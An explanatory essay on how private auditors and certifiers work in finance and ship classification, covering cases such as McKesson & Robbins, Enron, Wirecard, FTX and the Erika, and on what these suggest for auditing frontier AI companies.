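# Private auditing in finance and safety regulation, and its lessons for auditing frontier AI

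## What an audit is and who takes part in one

An audit is a check of a claim against evidence, done so that other people can rely on the result. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, but similar checks cover ships, aircraft, medical devices and, very recently, the companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier AI). The auditor is often a private firm, and the company it audits often chooses and pays it.

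Audits are needed because people have to act on claims they cannot check themselves. An investor cannot count the stock in a company's warehouses. Someone buying an electric kettle cannot see whether the insulation inside will keep the current away from the metal body. Publishing more information helps only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the details that matter for AI safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. For instance, a full account of how a company stops its model from helping with a biological weapon would also be useful to anyone trying to get around the safeguards.

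The cheapest option is to let a company check itself, since it already has the information and expertise. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, discusses this option. Internal checks have the best access to the relevant material, and in 2024 they were more mature than external ones. But people may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves, and companies often keep the results private. Forcing companies to publish could backfire, because a firm that must disclose whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. NTIA concluded that both internal and independent checks matter, and that the independent check often starts from the company's self-assessment.

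### The parties

Accountancy has the most detailed definitions of the roles in an audit. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international accountancy standard for checks on things other than past financial results, requires at least three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for what is being examined (the auditee), and the users of the report. The auditee can be one of the users but not the only one. Work that nobody else will rely on is closer to consulting.

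The IAASB allows the auditee's management, a legislature, the users or somebody else to hire the auditor. In an auditee-pays model, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor's customer is the company whose claims the auditor should doubt. The regulator, where there is one, may require the audit, write the rules that the auditor applies, license auditors, read their reports, or do the auditing itself.

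"Third party" has a stricter meaning than most people give it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary for the field, defines a first party as the provider of the product, a second party as someone with an interest in using it, and a third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is still a first party, and regulators protecting consumers count as second parties. Writers on AI usually use the term more loosely. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count pre-release testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes as third-party assessment.

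ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result of the check. An audit firm that shares no owner or director with its client can still want the client to pass, because it hopes to be hired again next year.

### Audit, inspection, certification, accreditation and evaluation

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new kettle, and a published standard limits how hot the handle may get and how much current may leak from the wiring. Several activities might follow, and ISO/IEC have a term for each.

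Testing means determining a characteristic by following a set procedure, as when a laboratory boils the kettle and measures the handle. In inspection, an engineer then examines the kettle and decides whether it meets the requirements, using professional judgement where the standard is general (for example, "no part shall be easy to dislodge").

An audit is a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far stated requirements are met. It can cover a product, a process or a management system. For the kettle, an auditor might visit the factory to check whether staff test each batch, record complaints and hold back faulty units. The requirements have to exist before the audit begins. Otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect, and the auditee can argue afterwards about what it was supposed to do.

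Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the requirements are met. On a kettle, it usually takes the form of a mark on the base. A statement by the manufacturer itself is only a declaration. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it.

An accreditation body assesses laboratories and certifiers, and formally recognizes those that are competent, impartial and consistent. It leaves the evaluation of products to the certifier. Its authority may come from a government, from contracts or from the market's acceptance.

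"Evaluation" is the word that causes the most confusion in AI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. This produces a measurement, which is neither a pass nor a fail unless there is a limit to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Their audits include both. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" to cover exploratory evaluations and monitoring too, so the same work can have different names in different papers. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the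 pledge accepts either, a company could keep it by commissioning a few tests with no pass mark.

### Three steps, which different people can take

Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, divide any audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the kettle, somebody decides how long to boil it and where on the handle to put the thermometer, somebody boils it and records the readings, and somebody decides whether the readings are good enough or more tests are needed, then writes the report. For an AI model, the steps might be choosing a set of test questions about dangerous biology, running the model on them, and deciding what its score implies.

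Each step can go wrong separately. An auditor using a poor method can get an accurate answer to the wrong question. Evidence can be selective, especially if the auditee supplies it. Even with good evidence, an auditor can judge too leniently.

The steps also call for different skills. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and sees little reason for one organisation to do both. For example, the people who try to break into a company's computers need not work alongside those who write the overall risk assessment. On this view, it is odd that papers such as Brundage and colleagues' treat the two as one activity. Buck also suspects that, during the main period of risk from AI, outsiders should generate only a fairly small share of the facts needed for a risk analysis, and the company should report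 the rest.

However, an assessor who only judges, and leaves most of the facts to the company, generally works with less reliable evidence. The IAASB advises auditors that evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the auditee, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than by asking about it.

Buck also distinguishes reports that give the facts behind their conclusions from reports that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". Buck calls the second kind "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. Brundage and colleagues see this as much of the point of an audit, because it lets outsiders benefit from evidence they cannot see. But readers of such a report cannot redo the reasoning and have to trust the auditor, so it matters a lot who the auditor is.

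### Four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues sort auditors into four types and describe what each tends to have or lack.

| Kind of auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | High, since the auditee neither picks nor pays it. Politics, corruption or the hope of an industry job can weaken it | Slow to expand | Can build expertise, especially where the public cares about the risk; may lack niche skills | Strong: legal powers and security clearances |
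| Private auditor that a public body appoints | Fairly high, but weaker if the auditor also sells the auditee other services | The appointment procedure adds delay | Specialist | Less than a public body; may need clearance |
| Private auditor that the auditee chooses | At risk, because the auditor wants repeat business | Flexible; the market can grow with demand | Specialist | Less than a public body; may need clearance |
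| Internal auditor | Low; shares the employer's pressure to cut costs and ship products | Immediately available, though this depends on the company's size | Knows the product best; may miss its effects outside the company | Usually the best, unless managers restrict it |

None of the four is best on every count. The auditor with the easiest access has the least independence, and the most independent one has trouble hiring quickly. The auditee-pays model can supply many audits quickly, which partly explains why it is so common despite its obvious weakness. Stein and colleagues think independence should take priority where the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, and checking is expensive or involves sensitive information.

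The types are idealised. Stein and colleagues built them from the auditing literature and did not score real auditors. They note that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest because they also do consulting. An auditor's position within a column can also change. For example, an internal auditor is better placed when answering to the board than to the managers under scrutiny.

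### How sure the auditor is

When an auditor reports no problem with a claim, the report can carry one of two levels of assurance, which accountants call reasonable and limited. The IAASB defines both in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the auditor gives the wrong conclusion when the information contains a material error. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, while limited assurance allows a higher risk as long as the work still meaningfully increases users' confidence.

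Suppose the kettle maker claims to have tested every kettle it sold last year. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the factory manager, compare the number of tests each quarter with the number of sales, and ask about any quarter that looks odd. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also pick a sample of serial numbers, trace each one to a test record, watch tests being done, and repeat some of them.

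The wording of the conclusion differs too. An auditor giving reasonable assurance says that the claim is correct in all material respects, while one giving limited assurance says only that they found nothing to suggest it is wrong. It is easy to read too much into the limited form, because finding nothing is weak evidence if the auditor did not look very hard. Limited assurance also ranges from slightly better than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so the IAASB expects the report to summarise what the auditor did.

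Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, and they have to use judgement throughout. They can change the chance that their own procedures miss a mistake, but they do not directly influence how error-prone the subject is or how well the auditee's own controls catch mistakes. A conclusion about a process also covers only the period under audit, so it does not guarantee that the factory will keep testing next year.

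Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level two, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. At level four, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they rated the best existing practice at level one and considered levels three and four not yet feasible.

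Level four, the top of this scale, seems to require more than accountants usually do. The IAASB tells auditors to stay sceptical but lets them accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. An auditor at level four could not assume that records are genuine.

### What there is to audit at an AI company

Stein and colleagues list three things an audit can examine. The first is the model, including what it can do, how it behaves, and how it affects its users. Auditors can test a model using only its inputs and outputs (black-box access), study its internal workings (white-box access), or have some degree of access in between (grey-box access). The second is security, meaning whether an intruder could get at the company's software and data. The third is governance, which includes how the company identifies risks, what limits it has set for itself, who is responsible for what,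 and what happens in an emergency.

Model tests get most of the attention, but their limits are fairly severe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the organisation as a whole, partly because a model can do harm without ever going on sale. Even an excellent test of a company's public products will miss a powerful model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues also warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Auditing the whole organisation requires inside access, which the nonprofit METR gained at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

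It is harder to decide what to audit against. The kettle has a published standard, but much of AI has no agreed one. Offering less certainty does not solve this, because the IAASB holds that criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance. An auditor can check the claim "Before release, the company ran the tests in its safety policy, and the scores were below the policy's limits", but not the claim "This model is safe". However, a company can pass the first kind of audit by writing itself an easy policy.

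### How one would know whether audits work

Evidence on whether auditors tell the truth, and whether anyone is safer as a result, comes from history, theory and experiments, which have different weaknesses. The historical record shows how institutions behaved under real pressure, including in disasters, but nobody can rerun the history with a different auditor. Theory can help predict which arrangements should tempt auditors to distort their findings, but not how strong the temptation is in practice. Researchers can measure that in experiments by changing who pays the auditor and keeping everything else the same, but they usually do so in only one industry and one place.

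Statistical studies cover far more audits, but the companies that choose strict auditors may already have been more careful. Comparisons between industries cover only a handful of cases, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that theirs describes who does the auditing and does not directly measure how well it works. Experience at AI companies is the most relevant evidence but covers the shortest period. Laws show what their drafters wanted, which may differ from what happens in practice. The IAASB sensibly tells auditors in this position that consistent evidence of different kinds is ordinarily stronger than the same items taken one by one, and that they need to check further where the kinds disagree.

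## How private firms came to audit company accounts

### Britain makes audits compulsory, twice

Until 1844, creating a corporation in Britain required a royal charter or a private Act of Parliament, and both were expensive. Many businesses sold shares without either, and complaints of fraud grew. According to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a history prepared for a British inquiry into the audit market, a parliamentary committee under William Gladstone considered whether letting companies incorporate by registration would reduce fraud or increase it. The committee hoped that regular accounts, "if honestly made and fairly audited", would draw attention to a company's real condition. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 therefore let companies incorporate by registration and required those that did to have their accounts audited.

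Under the Act, shareholders had to appoint at least one auditor, who could inspect the books at any reasonable time. The auditors either confirmed the accounts or reported why they would not, and every shareholder received a copy. This system resembled the modern one but achieved little, because the Act did not ensure that the auditor understood accounting or was independent of the directors.

In 1856 Parliament made the audit optional by moving it into a set of model rules that companies could reject, because the minister responsible did not want to put any obstacle in the way of new companies. The optional rules were better than the earlier compulsory ones. For instance, they barred anyone with an interest in the company's dealings, other than as a shareholder, from auditing it. They also had the company set the auditor's pay, so the auditee-pays model is nearly as old as the statutory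 audit. The shareholders were supposed to be the auditor's customers, but the directors ran the company from day to day.

Compulsory audits returned first for banks, after City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878. The bank's June balance sheet showed a comfortable £1.5 million of equity, according to Button, Knott and colleagues in *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* (2015). By September there were rumours about the bank, and it asked other Scottish banks for help. They insisted on an independent examination of its accounts, which found large loans to a few weak borrowers, and then refused to help. Accountants later put the shortfall at £5.2 million. The shareholders had unlimited liability, so they had to cover it, and only a third could pay the first demand in full. Seven directors and managers went to prison.

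Other banks voluntarily hired outside auditors to reassure their shareholders, and the Companies Act 1879 then required bank audits. Parliament made audits compulsory again for most other companies in 1900, but did not restrict the work to people with professional qualifications or special experience until 1948.

Meanwhile, judges had settled how much an auditor had to do. In 1896, the Court of Appeal cleared the auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill, who had accepted the manager's exaggerated figures for the stock of cotton and yarn. Lord Justice Lopes said an auditor was "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and could trust the company's established staff unless something looked suspicious. Another judge said that auditors had no duty to count stock.

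### Why Congress left audits to private accountants

The United States had no general federal audit requirement until after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required audited accounts from companies selling new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and extended regular reporting to companies whose shares were already trading.

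An early version of the 1933 bill would have given the audits to government employees. Colonel Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, argued against this before the Senate committee. He said that private accountants already knew the companies' books and could work faster and more cheaply, and that people like them would not leave private practice for a government job. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." He persuaded the committee to drop the plan.

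Congress chose private auditing without working out the public alternative in any detail, although people on both sides of later debates treated the choice as a considered decision. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) found that senators at the hearings asked the same questions repeatedly and the chairman hurried Carter along. The chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, which was going to administer the 1933 Act, told them he did not know what auditors did. The committee planned to pay government auditors out of registration fees that would have covered only very limited audits. It also gave little attention to auditors' independence, even though with government auditors companies would not have needed to pay their own. Congress's choice is therefore weak evidence that private auditing was the better option.

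Existing practice probably mattered more than the arguments. Carter told the committee that 85% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. A more recent paper, *Public Company Auditing Around Securities Exchange Act*, uses several decades of annual reports to show that most public companies had audits before the SEC required them, and that they chose auditors with signs of independence and competence. This is a point in favour of private auditing, since the law did not yet force companies to buy audits, but it does not show how thorough those audits were.

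Congress gave auditors a reason besides conscience to be careful. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors could sue an accountant for negligence even though the company paid the accountant's fees.

### McKesson & Robbins

Within five years, a fraud showed how little an audit might involve. F. Donald Coster, the president of the drug company McKesson & Robbins, was a swindler whose real name was Philip Musica. He had invented a trade in crude drugs. Canadian suppliers supposedly stored the goods, and a firm called Manning & Company supposedly handled the money. According to Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1*, fictitious inventory and customer debts made up more than 20% of the company's reported assets at the end of 1937. Coster shot himself in December 1938, as the fraud was being exposed.

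TIME's *ACCOUNTING* reports that he hired Price, Waterhouse & Co. in 1925, used its audits to win the backing of respectable bankers, and kept the fictitious department's paperwork in excellent order. A Price Waterhouse man called it "the best-run department in the business" when the news broke.

The auditors had seen forged monthly statements from Manning & Company. They had also received letters from the five suppliers, posted directly to the auditors' offices, confirming how much stock each one held. But they had not gone to look at the drugs. Wiesen notes that the SEC found that auditors often inspected stock and wrote to customers to confirm their debts, but that the profession did not require either.

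The profession made both procedures standard in 1939. The American Institute of Accountants' *Experiences with Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1940) records a session that accountants held in October 1940 on how the changes were working. Today, if stock is a significant item and attending the count is practical, an auditor who doesn't attend has to justify the omission.

The new rules dealt with only part of the problem. The suppliers' letters were the kind of outside evidence that auditors normally trust, but they were worthless because Coster controlled the people who sent them.

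### How a financial audit works

A modern audit relies on accounting standards, which specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. In the United States, a private nonprofit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes these standards under the SEC's oversight, as NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) explains. The auditor judges whether the accounts follow the standards in all material respects, not whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

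An error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of profit before tax. For a retailer with $40 million of profit, the auditor might plan to catch errors that add up to more than $2 million. Smaller errors can still be material, for instance if they turn a loss into a profit.

Next, the auditor looks at internal controls, which are the company's own arrangements for preventing and catching errors. The retailer might have one employee approve a purchase, another pay for it and a third compare the payments with the bank statement. The auditor picks some payments and checks whether the employees followed these steps. If the controls work, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions.

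The audit risk formula shows how much less:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material error that the auditor misses. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's checks fail to find it.

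Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The chance that the accounts contain a material error when the auditor starts checking them is 40% (0.8 × 0.5). To reach an audit risk of 5%, the auditor can miss no more than one such error in eight, which is a detection risk of 12.5%.

This determines the size of the sample. Suppose, for simplicity, that a material error would mean at least 5% of the retailer's invoices were false, and that the auditor always recognises a false invoice. The chance that a random sample of *n* invoices contains no false ones is then at most 0.95 to the power *n*. With 41 invoices, this is just over 12%, which is low enough. The table gives the result for better and worse controls.

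| Control risk | Detection risk the auditor can accept | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (good controls) | 31.25% | 23 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
| 100% (no useful controls) | 6.25% | 55 |

The inputs are judgements, and many auditors use words such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages. More seriously, the formula suits honest mistakes much better than fraud by senior managers. Managers can override the controls, which takes control risk to 100%. If they also forge the invoices well enough to fool the auditor, detection risk is also close to 100%, and audit risk rises to nearly 80%. Checking 500 forged invoices instead of 41 hardly helps, because the auditor needs a different kind of evidence.

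At the end of the audit, the auditor gives an opinion. A clean (or "unqualified") opinion means the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a specific problem, and an adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. For a listed company, anything but a clean opinion is serious news, so the company has a strong reason to argue with its auditor before the opinion comes out.

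### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was one of the largest companies in the United States by reported revenue. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, had audited it since the 1980s. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million was for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and some of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen, so in some areas the firm was checking its own work or that of former colleagues.

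Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses, several of them run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave a partnership out of its accounts if an outside investor supplied at least 3% of the capital and certain other conditions held. Some partnerships did not meet these conditions. Others relied on Enron's own shares to cover their losses, which worked only while the share price stayed high. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals, on top of its normal audit fees.

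People at Andersen saw the danger. In February 2001, senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive accounting and the prospect of fees reaching $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters that spring.

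In October 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. In November it corrected its accounts back to 1997, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy. As the SEC began asking questions, the Houston staff of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

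The consulting, which many people blamed, can't be the whole explanation, since Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose from the audit alone. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which makes it seem odd that the firm took such a risk for one client. But Andersen did not make decisions as a single person would, and Enron was much more important to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account than to the firm as a whole.

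### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In June 2002, the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted misreporting $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. Several of its main provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong at Enron.

| Subject | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of auditors | Firms largely reviewed one another | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines them |
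| Consulting | Auditors could sell their clients most services | Auditors may not sell audit clients bookkeeping, internal auditing, the design of financial systems and several other services |
| Partner rotation | The profession's own rules allowed seven years | The lead and reviewing partners must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay |
| Hiring the auditor | Management often had the main say | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor |
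| Internal controls | Most companies had no duty to report on them | Management assesses them every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives an opinion too |

The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. It registers the accounting firms that audit public companies and sets auditing standards. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so its funding doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

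Congress did not change who pays for the audit. The directors on the audit committee are independent of management, so having them choose the auditor is an improvement on leaving the choice to the finance chief. But they are still part of the company being audited, and they may not want a scandal either. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the US watchdog group POGO, argues that the Act left auditing's "fundamental problem intact" and did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. The second complaint is a bit unfair, since bad lending and inflated credit ratings had a lot to do with that crisis, and an audit of past accounts is not designed to stop either.

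### Wirecard and FTX

Wirecard was a German payments company and a member of the country's main share index. It was outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction, but by the time it collapsed, EU law had similar rules on auditors' consulting work, rotation and public oversight. EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms that remained after Andersen's fall, gave it clean opinions for about a decade. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that was supposedly in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. The banks said the documents for those accounts were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

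For several years, EY had accepted confirmations from the trustee who supposedly managed the money instead of getting them directly from the bank, a failure that independence rules do little to prevent. The case closely resembles McKesson & Robbins, where the outsiders who vouched for the assets were also part of the scheme. Journalists at the *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, so EY had grounds for suspicion even by the lenient standard of 1896. In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY and banned it from taking on new listed clients in the country for two years.

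The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Armanino had audited its American business and Prager Metis its main international company, and both gave clean opinions on the 2021 accounts. Because FTX was privately owned, the PCAOB did not inspect these audits, although both firms had registered with it, and no law required an auditor's opinion on FTX's internal controls. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier handled Enron's bankruptcy, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. The SEC later accused Prager Metis of failing to understand the risk from FTX's close relationship with Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder also owned. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the accusation.

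Wirecard is the more worrying case for anyone designing an audit system, because most of the usual safeguards were in place. FTX mainly shows that the rules covered the wrong set of companies. Customers had entrusted it with as much money as a large financial institution holds, but its legal audit requirements depended on whether it sold shares to the public.

### The expectations gap

Each of these failures led people to ask what the audit had been for. The public expects more of an audit than auditors promise, and accountants call this difference the "expectations gap". Many people expect the auditor to find any serious fraud and to warn them if the company is about to fail. The auditor promises reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Auditors also have to consider whether the company can stay in business over roughly the next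 year, but they don't guarantee that it will.

The gap between what audits provide and what people expect of them dates back to at least the 1930s. In 1933, nine leading accounting firms wrote to the New York Stock Exchange that investors should not underrate audits or exaggerate the protection they give. Around the same time, the profession replaced "we certify" in its reports with "in our opinion", but Congress put the word "certified" into both securities Acts anyway. In the 1970s, the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, which sponsored Wiesen's study, found that many users of financial statements thought the auditor, not management, was responsible for producing them.

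Better explanations would correct that sort of misunderstanding, but they would not have helped at McKesson & Robbins, where investors reasonably assumed that someone had checked the inventory. The standards were too low in that case, and the profession raised them. At Wirecard, the German regulator concluded that EY had breached its existing duties. The gap is therefore not just the public's mistake, though that view is convenient for auditors.

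People also disagree about whom the auditor serves. Wiesen's study came out of an argument between people who wanted auditors to report illegal conduct to the government and people who thought this would ruin the audit, because managers would stop confiding in auditors. Both sides claimed the support of the 1933 Congress, and according to the study's foreword, both overstated it. The second argument has some force, since auditors rely on staff to explain things, but managers who are committing fraud would not be candid anyway.

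This history consists mostly of failures, so it is a poor guide to how well audits work overall. Suppose audits deter 90 of 100 managers who would otherwise falsify their accounts, and miss the other 10. The record would contain 10 frauds, each with a clean audit opinion, and would omit the 90 managers who were deterred. It would look the same if audits deterred nobody and only 10 managers were ever tempted. Auditors also make companies correct errors before publication, and outsiders rarely hear about it. The scandals are good evidence of how an audit can fail, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate or show that a reform reduced it.

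### Where the PCAOB and British reform stand in late 2026

This uncertainty matters now because both the American and British governments have become less keen on audit regulation. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate took the provision out. The SEC has since cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), by the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

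Kramer is mainly concerned about the inspection results. PCAOB inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits and report how often the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four, the rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's fell from 37% to 5% in two years. With 64 audits inspected per firm, a drop this large is very unlikely to be luck. The firms may have improved, but Kramer calculates that their earlier rate of improvement would have brought the 2025 figure down only to about 14% to 17%. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected, though he admits this is speculation. The reports came out months later than the year before, and the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. The law keeps discussions between inspectors and firms confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the audits got better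 or the inspections became more lenient.

The PCAOB is also changing how it works. Its *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* describes shifting inspections towards firms' quality control systems and reserving enforcement for significant violations. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Meanwhile, the SEC set up its own accounting enforcement unit, which will also cover audit quality and independence, according to Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* (2026). Some of the PCAOB's role may move to the SEC even without a merger.

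The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, and later that year proposals emerged to replace Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), with a stronger body. Successive governments delayed the bill, and in January 2026 ministers dropped it. They cited economic growth, a shortage of parliamentary time, and a "less pressing" need for reform because audits had improved (Grogan-Fenn, 2026, *Regulation Regression*). A week earlier, the head of the FRC, Richard Moriarty, had urged them to legislate in "peacetime" and not wait for another collapse.

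The government still intends to give the FRC full statutory powers. The FRC is moving from checking individual audits towards checking firm-wide quality systems (City AM, 2026, *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision*). This should be cheaper, and it may catch problems that affect many audits at once. But a firm with excellent procedures can still accept a forged bank confirmation from one client. In July, the FRC's annual review found that audit quality was improving but uneven (Umesh, 2026, *FRC publishes ARAQ 2026, reports audit quality improving but uneven*). By September, ministers were promising to sharply cut the cost of corporate reporting (Prickett, 2026, *U.K. promises corporate reporting reforms will slash compliance costs*).

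## How private bodies came to certify ships, boilers, electrical goods and medical devices

London's marine insurers lost money when ships sank, so they were paying people to inspect ships about eighty years before Parliament first required companies to have their accounts audited. In the next century, insurers of boilers and buildings set up their own checks for the same reason, and governments mostly adopted these checks. The EU's system for products began instead with lawmakers, who required the check and left the manufacturer to choose and pay the checker.

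### Ships

In the 1750s, an underwriter who wanted to know whether a ship was sound had to inspect it or rely on what other people said. In 1760, underwriters and merchants doing business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to share the work. Its surveyors graded each hull with a vowel, from A down to U, and the equipment as good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the words, so the best ships became "A1", according to *Classification societies* (2022), a paper by IACS, the main international association of the bodies that now do this work.

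Underwriters paid for the inspections by subscribing to the society's register. The University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* describes how the society fined subscribers who showed their copy of the register to outsiders. Shipbuilders paid nothing for an entry, so the surveyors had little reason to overrate their ships.

The register was still unfair. In 1797, the society decided that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. Angry shipowners started a rival register in 1799. Most ships appeared in both, and people began to suspect that each register graded ships to suit its own side. Their combined subscribers fell from 358 in 1800 to 238 in 1833, by which time both were almost out of money.

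The rival underwriters' and shipowners' registers merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new Lloyd's Register had 721 subscribers in its first year, but it had also cut the price from ten guineas to three, so its impartiality was not the only attraction. It paid most of its surveyors £150 to £200 a year, when a skilled worker in a city earned about £50. It barred them from investing in ships they inspected and moved them between ports so that they would not get too friendly with local builders. It also began writing rules for how to build a ship, and owners who followed them got fewer inspections and cheaper insurance.

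Parliament then turned some of these private rules into law. In 1864 it required anchor cables to be tested to Lloyd's Register's specifications. Less scrupulous testing firms soon appeared, and in 1871 the government asked Lloyd's Register to do all the testing. From 1874, Lloyd's Register also refused to class ships that sat too low in the water, which usually meant the owner had overloaded them. One owner sued and lost. Parliament made a similar load limit compulsory in 1890.

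Insurers elsewhere copied the idea. Bureau Veritas began in Antwerp in 1828, and Norwegian insurers' common rules led to the founding of Det Norske Veritas in 1864. These bodies, known as classification societies, now also issue many of the safety certificates that international treaties require, on behalf of the country where the ship is registered. Aviation regulators also delegate some of their work, though often to aircraft manufacturers' own staff.

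The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) estimates that its members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. A classification society approves a ship's design, watches its construction, and then surveys it on a five-year cycle, with a brief check each year and a thorough one at the end. Surveyors examine samples because they can't inspect every plate and pipe. IACS warns that a certificate shows only that the ship meets the society's rules and doesn't guarantee that it is seaworthy.

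### Switching societies, and the Erika

At some point shipowners became the customers, and they now pay the society and can switch to another one. Lloyd's Register advertises a "hassle-free" process for owners who want to switch to it.

The oil tanker *Erika* showed how ship classification could fail. Built in 1975, it had sailed under three flags and eight names, and four societies had classed it in turn. French investigators could not establish who ultimately owned it. According to CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, the official French inquiry, the owners moved it from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in June 1998, just as a five-year survey was due. RINA's surveyor had already found defects in almost everything he examined and considered the ship unacceptable without major repairs. RINA gave the ship its highest class after work at a yard in Montenegro.

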